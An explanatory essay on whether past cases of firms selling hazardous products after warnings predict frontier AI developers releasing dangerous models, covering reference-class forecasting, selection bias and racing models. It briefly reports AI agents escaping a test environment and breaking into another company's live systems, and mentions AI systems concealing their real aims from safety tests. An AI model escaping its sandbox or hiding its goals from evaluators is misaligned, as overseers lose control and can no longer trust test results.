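# How well hazardous-technology precedents predict frontier AI developers' deployment choices

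## The precedents and the prediction drawn from them

Several industries, most famously asbestos and tobacco, kept selling products for years after credible warnings that those products cause serious harm. Some researchers predict from this history that the companies building the most capable AI systems will also release systems they have reason to think are dangerous. Whether they will depends on why the earlier firms kept selling and whether the same reasons apply to AI companies.

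A precedent here is a past case in which a firm kept selling or using a technology after a credible warning of serious harm. The usual list has six cases. The first clear warning about asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre whose dust causes a fatal cancer, came in 1898, and manufacturers used it for most of the following century, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). American cigarette executives met in December 1953 to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research, according to Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In 1925, many experts warned of the health effects of leaded petrol, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available, but oil companies still added lead, according to the agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings*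 (2013). Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont saw signs of liver damage in rats exposed to PFAS, the synthetic "forever chemicals", and the company suppressed the evidence, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Merck learned from its own trial in 2000 that patients on its painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older drug, and sold Vioxx until 2004. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed in service after faulty flight-control software brought down a Lion Air flight, and a second one crashed within five months, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

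| Product | First credible warning | End of sale, or correction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 2005, when a ban across the European Union took full effect | 107 |
| Cigarettes | 1953 at the latest | None: still on sale in 2026 | 72 and counting |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 2012, by which time nearly all countries had phased it out | 87 |
| PFAS | About 1961, inside DuPont | 2015 for one compound, PFOA, at the large makers; many others still on sale | About 54 for PFOA |
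| Vioxx | 2000 | 2004, when Merck withdrew it | 4 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018, the first crash | March 2019, grounding; November 2020, US approval of the redesigned software | Under half a year to the grounding, 2 to the correction |

The intervals run from months to more than a century, and they measure different things. Merck withdrew Vioxx itself, but aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX and governments banned asbestos and leaded petrol. Legislators were therefore responsible for part of the longest delays. The starting dates are also debatable. Barkett and colleagues report that engineers raised concerns while Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration were still certifying the MAX, which would put the first warning before the aircraft carried any passengers.

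### What AI companies release, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. A model is a very large set of numerical parameters, produced by training, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a working program. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, by offering an app, providing an interface on which other companies can build products, or publishing the parameters for download.

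Deployment is a broader term than release and means putting a model to use. In a general release, almost anyone may use the model. In a restricted release, the developer admits only selected customers or blocks the dangerous capabilities for most users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and developer-hosted access as strategies that might suit different levels of risk. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own work, whether or not the model is ever released.

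Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development because the system already works and produces value, though only inside the organisation that built it. Its risks differ from those of a public product. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start the training of further models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it generates none of the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that follow a public release. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own AI research.

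Leaded petrol did most of its damage once motorists burned it, so the decision to sell it mattered most. An AI model can do damage before release, which complicates the comparison with older products. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their test environment while still under evaluation and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could therefore obey every warning against release and still cause harm. A restricted release is also ambiguous, since it may be a real sacrifice of revenue or just the first stage of an ordinary launch. Anyone who predicts that AI companies will "go ahead" has to say which of these acts would count.

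### What counts as a warning

A "warning" here means information available to a firm that its product may cause serious harm. Warnings vary in source, strength and specificity.

DuPont's rat studies came from inside the firm, while the experts who objected to leaded petrol in 1925 were outside the companies that wanted to sell it. The source matters because outsiders cannot act on an internal warning they never hear about, and a firm can publicly dispute evidence from outside. Warnings also vary in strength, and a few sick rats justify less confidence than an aircraft crash. The European Environment Agency distinguishes early warnings from "loud and late" ones, but observes that the loud ones often went unheeded for a long time too. Weak evidence therefore does not fully explain the delay, though it must be part of the explanation.

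The AI case looks most unusual in how unspecific the warnings are. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail the next morning. AI executives have given more general warnings. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI.

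No head of a firm in the six precedents gave a warning this grave. But these warnings concern a whole technology over a period of years, and an executive can accept the figure while sincerely believing that next month's model is safe. The Vioxx warning concerned a single drug, and its nearest equivalent in AI is a test result showing that a particular model is dangerous. A developer that releases the model after such a result, without fixing the problem, comes much closer to repeating the precedent than one that releases a model after a general forecast of catastrophe.

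### The argument in numbered premises

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a compact version of the inference. It begins with the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months and sold with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. It goes on to the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, and to the gas leak of 1984 at Bhopal in India, where a subsidiary of Union Carbide had neglected maintenance and training as profits fell. From these cases it moves to a future in which similar pressures lead companies to release unsafe AI systems. Barkett and colleagues argue at greater length from *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. With the steps written out, the reasoning is as follows:

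1. Firms that received credible warnings of serious harm usually went ahead.
2. They went ahead because of their incentives and organisational habits.
3. Frontier developers have the same incentives and habits.
4. No difference between AI and the earlier products cancels the effect of those incentives and habits.

Therefore frontier developers will probably go ahead too.

The word "usually" in premise 1 is a claim about frequency, and so far it is a guess. Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode, in their chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, conclude that companies have frequently neglected early warnings, and that in virtually every case they reviewed the industry saw a profit in continuing. However, their evidence consists of prominent case studies, most of which were written about because they ended badly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own cases show how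 the dynamics operate, but not how often they end in failure.

Premise 2 covers two different explanations. In the first, managers weigh the cost of caution against the profit of going ahead and knowingly choose the profit. Scholars of organisations call such a manager an "amoral calculator". The second, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*, is that harm can happen without anyone choosing it. Engineers had documented erosion of the rocket seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan calls this drift the normalization of deviance.

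Barkett and colleagues attribute it to four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, internal divisions that keep safety information from the people who could act on it, and regulators' loss of independence. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, aviation, healthcare and rail.

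The choice between these explanations matters because fines and lawsuits should deter a manager who weighs penalties against profit, but do much less to deter one who honestly believes the product is safe. If Vaughan's account is the better one, the evident sincerity of many people at AI companies doesn't rebut the argument from precedent, because the people who launched *Challenger* were also sincere.

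The evidence for premise 3 is uneven, though some of the evidence on incentives is direct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* reports two remarks by Microsoft executives from around the launch of the company's AI-powered search engine in February 2023. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared that a race had begun, and Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, also treats competition among developers as a source of unsafe releases, though this is expert opinion, not a record of what firms did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination between rivals and the commercial benefits of reliability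 can all change the outcome. Anyone who relies on premise 3 has to show that competitive pressure changes testing or launch dates at the firms in question.

The evidence on habits is thinner. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned in public, and to developers that write, carry out and enforce the rules meant to constrain their own releases. They concede that the resignations and the repeated rewriting of those rules would also fit an industry that is learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at when developers revise their safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company says it will apply. Revisions should follow new findings about safety if the firms are learning, and competitive events such as a rival's launch if deviance is becoming normal.

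Premise 4 is the easiest to attack because it denies that any difference between the precedents and AI matters, and the list of possible differences is open-ended. Tobacco companies spread doubt about the dangers of their product, while AI companies, as Kayser-Bril observes, constantly talk about future dangers (he regards this as a strategy of its own). The people who run AI companies would also die in the worst outcomes they describe. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* defends the comparison with toxic chemicals but grants that minor changes to a model can alter how safe it is, which is hardly true of a molecule already in the water supply. But a difference counts against the prediction only if it changes what firms decide, and talking frankly about danger doesn't count if they release their systems anyway.

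*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a more general doubt. A technology may be very hard to make safe without people using it unsafely, because they can limit their use to what engineers have made safe. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, and we should expect more caution when the stakes are higher. An AI system that visibly misbehaved would also be a poor product, so its developer would have commercial reasons to hold it back. This seems right when the misbehavior is visible, but the paper also notes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might try to appear safer than it is, which planes and rockets never do.

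### Three predictions under one name

Even if all four premises hold, "frontier developers will go ahead" could mean three different things. It could mean that a particular developer will ship a particular model after a particular warning about it, that at least one developer will ship after a warning, or that someone will ship a system capable of catastrophe. These claims can have very different probabilities, but people who argue about the precedents often shift from one to another.

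Historical cases apply most directly to forecasts about a single developer's decision. Even there, they supply only a starting probability, which should be adjusted for the strength of the warning and the firm's position. A forecast that at least one developer will ship is much more likely to come true. If each of five developers has a 0.3 probability of shipping after a warning, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one ships is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. In general, for n developers with probability p each, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Independence is a simplification, because real developers watch one another. If all five decisions depended on one common fact, such as whether a government forbade the release, the probability would stay at 0.3. Still, someone can consistently think that most developers are conscientious and expect at least one of them to ship despite a warning.

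The precedents are least helpful for the catastrophic system. A developer must first build such a system, and may then release it without anyone having ignored a warning. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. A company under competitive pressure deploys what looks like a useful and harmless product, because its tests failed to uncover the system's real aims.

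Once a dangerous system exists, the probability that its developer ships it is ws + (1 − w)u, where w is the probability that an adequate warning arrives, s is the probability that the developer ships despite the warning, and u is the probability that it ships when no warning comes. With invented values of 0.5 for w, 0.3 for s and 0.9 for u, the total is 0.6, of which ignored warnings contribute only 0.15. Halving s to 0.15 would lower the total only to 0.525.

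Asbestos, Vioxx and the other precedents are evidence about s, but they may mislead even there, since a manager who would sell cigarettes after a warning might not sell a product he believed could kill everyone, including himself. They give no estimate of w, which depends on how well developers can test their models. The formula also leaves out any harm a system does during testing or internal use, before the developer decides whether to ship it.

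## Choosing a reference class and correcting for selection

To estimate how often a warned developer will release its model anyway, a forecaster needs a set of past decisions, called the reference class. The share of those cases in which the outcome occurred is the base rate, and it depends on which cases the forecaster includes. The well-known collections of hazardous products consist mostly of products that firms went on selling.

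Forecasting from a reference class came out of research on why plans go wrong. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Such people take an "inside view", imagining how their own plan will unfold, rather than an "outside view" based on how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had made this mistake himself in 1976, while helping to write a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year into the work, he asked his colleagues how much longer they would need, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team finished eight years later.

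*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, which was to forecast the costs of large transport projects. The planner identifies a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and judges where the new project probably falls in it. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts on optimism and on "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters understate costs to win approval. Forecasting from past projects avoids both because it does not use the promoter's estimate. His *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends the method to managers who care about accuracy, and acknowledges that some do not, because optimistic estimates help them get projects started. The American Planning Association, which Flyvbjerg quotes, encouraged planners in 2005 to use the method alongside traditional ones.

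An AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model may be sincere but too optimistic, or it may be strategic, rather like a promoter's cost estimate for a transport project. A forecaster could instead use a base rate from other firms' behaviour. But a transport planner can include projects that came in on budget when calculating a base rate, and nobody has a comparable list of the products that firms held back.

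### One decision, many classes

Even with complete records, the forecaster would have to decide which ones to use. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help someone attack a power grid. The developer's decision whether to release the model belongs with manufacturers' decisions after learning that their products were toxic, software companies' decisions to ship programs with known security flaws, drug companies' decisions about compounds that failed a toxicity test, and the developer's own earlier release decisions. These classes probably have very different rates, and the details of the decision don't determine which rate is the right one.

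Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it troubles all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who treats her estimate as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case it should depend on. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. Past decisions by frontier developers about models that failed a safety test closely resemble the new case, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate. A class of every manufacturer warned of harm since 1898 is larger but resembles the new case much less.

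### When an analogy supports a prediction

Similarity is also too vague a standard, because any two decisions are alike in some respects. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the familiar case and the new one. Vertical relations connect each case's features to its outcome. Hesse thought an analogy supports a prediction only if the vertical relations are causal, so that the shared features are the ones that produced the outcome. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), also requires an explicit connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the outcome, and adds that there must be no good reason to think the connection fails in the new case.

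The argument from precedent relies on a vertical relation, that firms went ahead because of their incentives and habits, and a horizontal one, that AI developers have the same incentives and habits. A difference between AI and the earlier products matters only if it stops those incentives and habits from leading AI developers to go ahead too. For example, the fact that asbestos is a mineral and a language model is software matters only if being a mineral helped to make firms keep selling asbestos.

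The vertical relation, here the causal link between the profit motive and the decision to sell, is the hard one to establish from the six famous precedents, because every firm in them sold. Each had money to lose by stopping. Firms that withheld dangerous products presumably did too, and if so, the profit motive can't fully explain why the others went ahead. To find out what made the difference, we would need to compare the firms that sold with firms that held back.

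Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, argues that people use the term "outside view" too loosely. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses still involved a reference class, and he objected that the other methods benefit from a reputation that reference classes earned. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the similarities weaker.

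By that standard, the argument from the six precedents is an analogy. One rough test is whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. AI may not differ more in motive, since the precedents already include products as varied as a mineral, a painkiller and an airliner, and what they share is a seller with something to lose. But AI differs from all six in that a model can do harm before anyone sells it, and the people who decide whether to release it might die in the worst outcome. The precedents still have some value, but they don't justify the confidence we would place in a base rate.

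*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology to draw lessons about early control of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology that governments controlled from early on, while AI has uses throughout the economy, comes mainly from private companies and is hard to detect because it is software. Hatz answers that several uses of the analogy don't require close similarity. Writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, and they learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They also cite that plan to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously.

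This seems right, but predicting what a company will do is a different use of precedents and, unlike the others, requires close similarity. Governments decided whether to build the bomb, and they weren't trying to sell it. There was also only one early nuclear age. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's concern about reasoning from a single case, and Toby Ord's point that history supplies no direct counterfactuals. A forecaster who treats that one history as a reference class can only get a base rate of 0 or 100 per cent.

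### The "Late lessons" volumes as a sample

The two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* are the most natural source of a larger sample. The first contains fourteen case studies. For the second, the European Environment Agency chose topics on the advice of the volume's editor, who worked with an editorial team, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The agency then asked authors who had already studied their cases extensively to build their chapters around seven questions, and sent the chapters to peer reviewers.

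This is a reasonable way to find out why warnings fail, which was the agency's purpose, but it can't show how often they fail. Suppose firms ignored nine warnings out of ten in one world and one in ten in another. As long as both worlds produced plenty of warnings, an editor looking for ignored ones could fill a volume with fourteen cases in either, and the share of ignored warnings in each volume would be 100 per cent. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended.

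The agency's editors noticed part of the problem. While preparing the first volume, they asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but no suitable example emerged. The second volume includes a chapter on the subject, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

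### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

Their definition of a regulatory false positive has two parts. First, a regulator must have suspected a risk and imposed some measure to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Deciding only to study the risk further does not count. Second, later evidence must have justified at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more on the scale they used) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

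To sort the cases, they first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where they found no recent one they turned to national agencies and academies, and failing that to peer-reviewed journals. If the expert bodies disagreed, they usually rejected the claim of a false alarm, unless they found an explanation for the disagreement that most scientists in the field accepted. The chapter lists every case with its verdict, and a count of that list gives these totals:

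| Verdict | Cases | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | Evidence of safety was uncertain or in dispute |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Evidence showed a real hazard |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer | No regulator acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics had left out other hazards |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Reducing one risk could increase another |
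| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin | Regulators acted and the risk was not real |

The four remaining cases make up 4.5 per cent of the list. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never returned, and suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. After concerns arose in the late 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for years. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted to prepare for a crop disease that proved much milder than expected.

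Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives (warnings that nobody acted on), and that fear of false positives shouldn't prevent precaution. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation had a weak case for most of their own examples. It gives less support to the comparison with false negatives, because those critics supplied one set of cases, the agency's editors supplied the other, and neither set is a sample of all warnings.

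The strictness of the definition also affects the result. A case in which scientists still disagree counts against the critics, though later research may support them. On the extreme assumption that later research cleared all 32 undecided cases and that regulators had imposed measures in every one, the genuine false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise.

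The more important limit for predicting what companies do is that the review counts only government actions. If a firm voluntarily withdraws a product over a groundless alarm, the withdrawal isn't counted as a false positive. Hansen and Tickner mention firms that stop an activity for fear of liability, but set them aside. They list the morning-sickness drug Bendectin under "unregulated alarm", although its maker stopped selling it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits. Justified withdrawals aren't counted as false positives either, since the risk was real. The scarcity of regulatory false positives is therefore not evidence that firms rarely hold products back.

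### Collections of restraint

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, also selected cases by their outcome, but the outcome was restraint. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers looked for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm to others. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then chose promising ones to investigate.

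AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases that the group investigated and fourteen that it had not. The three are geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to the group's essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and deliberate-infection trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The essay attributes restraint mainly to social norms, especially where enforceable regulation backs them. It adds that regulators have reason to refuse approval, because they get the blame when something they approved goes badly and little credit when it goes well.

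But how tempted a decision maker is depends on how much of the gain it can keep. Pfizer and Moderna might have gained very little from releasing vaccines earlier, even though society would have benefited greatly. The essay treats uncertainty about how much decision makers stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also says that the value of AI will probably be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, in which case the restraint in those cases would tell us less about AI developers.

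Nuclear power also shows how hard it is to establish why someone held back. Hansen and Tickner emphasize financial causes. Orders for US plants had begun to fall sharply before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of the 191 plants they had under construction, under review, on order or announced. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. AI Impacts counters that safety regulation multiplied the cost of building US plants by ten. If so, safety concerns lay behind some decisions that look commercial, and a researcher could reasonably code the same cancelled plant as restraint or as ordinary business.

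Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected more cases. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. By Maas's count, his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. He notes that some projects ended because their backers thought them unworkable or too expensive, some because of infighting, and only a few out of genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

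One of his examples is closer to a proper reference class than the rest. States undertook or considered between about 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Because we have an approximate total as well as a count of the abandonments, we can estimate a meaningful abandonment rate. But that rate is for governments, some of which faced treaties and diplomatic pressure of a kind that a software company does not.

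Maas also explains why we are likely to undercount cases of restraint. People remember dangerous weapons and failures of arms control, but mostly forget weapons that were never built. When they do notice an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked. Maas is cautious about expecting similar restraint with AI. Past restraint was easier where a technology had a long and uncertain path to payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge or a hostile public, and he finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

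Pooling the collections of missed warnings and of restraint doesn't produce a meaningful rate either, because the result depends on how much effort the collectors put into finding cases. If we combine the fourteen cases in the agency's first volume with the three that AI Impacts investigated, someone went ahead in 82 per cent of them. If we combine the fourteen with Maas's 160 candidates instead, the share is 8 per cent.

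Neither kind of collection includes much from drug development, which must contain an enormous number of withheld products. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, and toxicity is a common reason. Companies drop many others earlier, after tests on cells or animals. A bad toxicity result is a specific warning about a specific product, like a failed safety test on an AI model. Vioxx is famous because Merck sold it, but most abandoned compounds had only a code number when their makers gave them up, so the public never hears of them.

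Still, not every abandoned compound reflects a company's free choice. A drug company can't sell a medicine without approval, and regulators can stop a trial. Once a company expects a refusal, dropping the compound saves it money. Many compounds also fail for several reasons at once, and a company loses little by dropping a weak candidate that is also toxic. The drug industry therefore shows that firms warned of a hazard hold back products in very large numbers when someone else can refuse them permission, but it is much weaker evidence about firms that don't need anyone else's permission.

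### Correcting the rate

We can easily calculate the effect of missing cases once we assume how many are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian has records of 20 decisions by warned firms, 18 to ship a product and 2 to withhold one. The recorded rate of shipping is 18/20, or 90 per cent. Now suppose that a withheld product is one-tenth as likely as a shipped one to enter the records. The 2 recorded cases then stand for about 20, and the corrected rate is 18/(18 + 20), or about 47 per cent.

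If the records contain s cases of shipping and h cases of withholding, the corrected shipping rate is s/(s + h/r), where r is how likely a withheld product is to enter the records relative to a shipped one. In the example, the corrected rate is 82 per cent if r is one-half and 15 per cent if r is one-fiftieth. Nobody has measured r for hazardous products. Maas's argument is a reason to think r is below 1, but it doesn't provide an estimate.

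The estimate is also fragile because it scales up a very small count of withheld products. If the historian had found one instead of two, the corrected rate with r at one-tenth would be 64 per cent, and with three it would be 37.5 per cent. With none, the formula returns 100 per cent whatever r is. A collection of missed warnings alone therefore always gives 100 per cent, and no adjustment can recover the cases it excludes by design.

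A second omission makes the shipping rate look too low, so correcting for selection doesn't always favour the companies. Firms sometimes ship after a warning and nothing bad happens, perhaps because the warning was wrong. Coffee sellers, for example, carried on through the pancreatic cancer scare, and they don't appear in lists of industrial scandals. The famous precedents were therefore selected both because the firm went ahead and because the product then did serious harm. For a forecast of whether a developer will ship, the harmless cases also count as shipping. If the historian in the example had missed 20 of them, the true figures would be 38 shipped and 20 withheld, and the rate would go back up to 66 per cent.

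It would be better to select cases by the warning and only then look at what the firm did. One could take every drug that showed a particular toxic effect in animals over a ten-year period, or every model that crossed a danger threshold in its developer's own tests, and follow each to its outcome. This is the only design here that gives a rate without a guess about r, but it is laborious and may be impossible where firms keep their test results secret.

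### One decision or many

Even if the corrected rate for single decisions is low, at least one release after a warning could still be very likely. For example, if each warned developer has a 20 per cent chance of shipping and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of five ships is 67 per cent. With ten decisions, it is 89 per cent. The same calculation applies to a single developer that makes several release decisions, each after a warning.

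Assuming independence overstates these figures if the 20 per cent is uncertain, as it must be when several reference classes compete. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that developers either never ship after a warning or do so 40 per cent of the time. The forecast for any single decision is still 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one release over five decisions is half of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 46 per cent, and over ten it is just under 50 per cent. Each further decision adds less, because the forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that no developer ever ships after a warning.

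Restraint must be nearly universal for even one exception to be unlikely. The chance of at least one release in ten independent decisions stays below 10 per cent only if the chance in each is about 1 per cent or less. How much one exception matters depends on the technology. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. A single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, norms and regulation that worked as well as they have for nuclear power would not be enough.

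## Developers who would share the catastrophe

A company building an AI system that could endanger the whole world has what we can call shared exposure, meaning that its decision-makers would suffer the catastrophe their product might cause. If the company lost control of the system and it killed everyone, the executives, engineers and investors would die too, along with their families. By contrast, a tobacco executive who believed the evidence against smoking could give up smoking and go on selling cigarettes.

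AI developers would share in a catastrophe they caused, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that they will behave like the firms in the precedents. Those firms' executives could expect to keep the money while the harm fell mostly on other people, often decades later. AI executives could not enjoy the profits if their product killed them, and neither insurance nor moving elsewhere would protect them. Their engineers and investors have the same reason to object, so a reckless chief executive ought to meet resistance inside the firm.

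In the precedents, however, developers did share some of the exposure. Oil executives and their children breathed the lead from car exhausts like everyone else. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who discovered that lead stopped engines from knocking, took several weeks off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. The following year he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. But the dose any one executive received from traffic was small and its effects were hard to notice, so leaded petrol is weak evidence of how executives would treat a danger that would kill them outright.

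### How much of the risk restrains a developer

Suppose an executive cares only about her own interests. Let B be the benefit she expects from building a powerful AI system, L her own loss in a catastrophe, and a the probability of catastrophe if her company builds. If nobody else could build such a system, holding back would remove the risk, and she would build only if B exceeded aL. But rivals may build systems of their own, which could kill her just as surely. Let r be the probability of catastrophe if only the rivals build. Her expected payoff is then B − aL if she builds and −rL if she doesn't, so self-interest favours building when

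B > (a − r)L.

If a is 10 per cent and r is 9 per cent, holding back lowers her chance of dying by only one percentage point. If we score her death as a loss of 100 units, her expected loss is 10 units if she builds and 9 if she doesn't. Any benefit above 1 unit is therefore enough for her to build, whereas without rivals she would need more than 10. Building can be in her interest even if she sincerely believes that the technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing her.

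If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals and would displace them, she may even estimate that a is lower than r. The right-hand side is then negative, and building looks like a way to protect herself, even at some financial loss. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a related argument that not building the technology may leave AI to authoritarian powers.

The value of r can also depend on what she does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and so is not in a developer's own interest. If her restraint slowed rivals and reduced r to 4 per cent, six percentage points would count against building instead of one. If every developer agreed to hold back, r would be zero and all ten points would count.

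Amodei's proposals fit this pattern. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's), but Amodei leaves limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 without any such agreement, though a short pause gives up little of B.

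People regularly accept small risks of death for money or pleasure, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. A big enough benefit could therefore outweigh even one percentage point of risk, even though L is large. The executive's own life is also a tiny part of what a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that she values her own life at $10 billion and that we value each of the world's eight billion lives at only $1 million. One percentage point of risk then costs her $100 million, which a founder might easily expect to gain in shares. It costs humanity $80 trillion, or 800,000 times as much.

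Most people do care about others. An executive who gave every death its full weight would have an enormous L, but she would also have to count everyone's benefits in B. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. AI executives are as exposed to disease as anyone else, so concern for their own lives can be a reason to go faster.

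### A race in which every team can die

The rule takes a and r as given, but how careful each developer is depends on what it expects from the others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this interaction in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Every team's payoff in a disaster is zero, so the model assumes that a disaster affects all teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

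In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a large µ means capability matters more than skipping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

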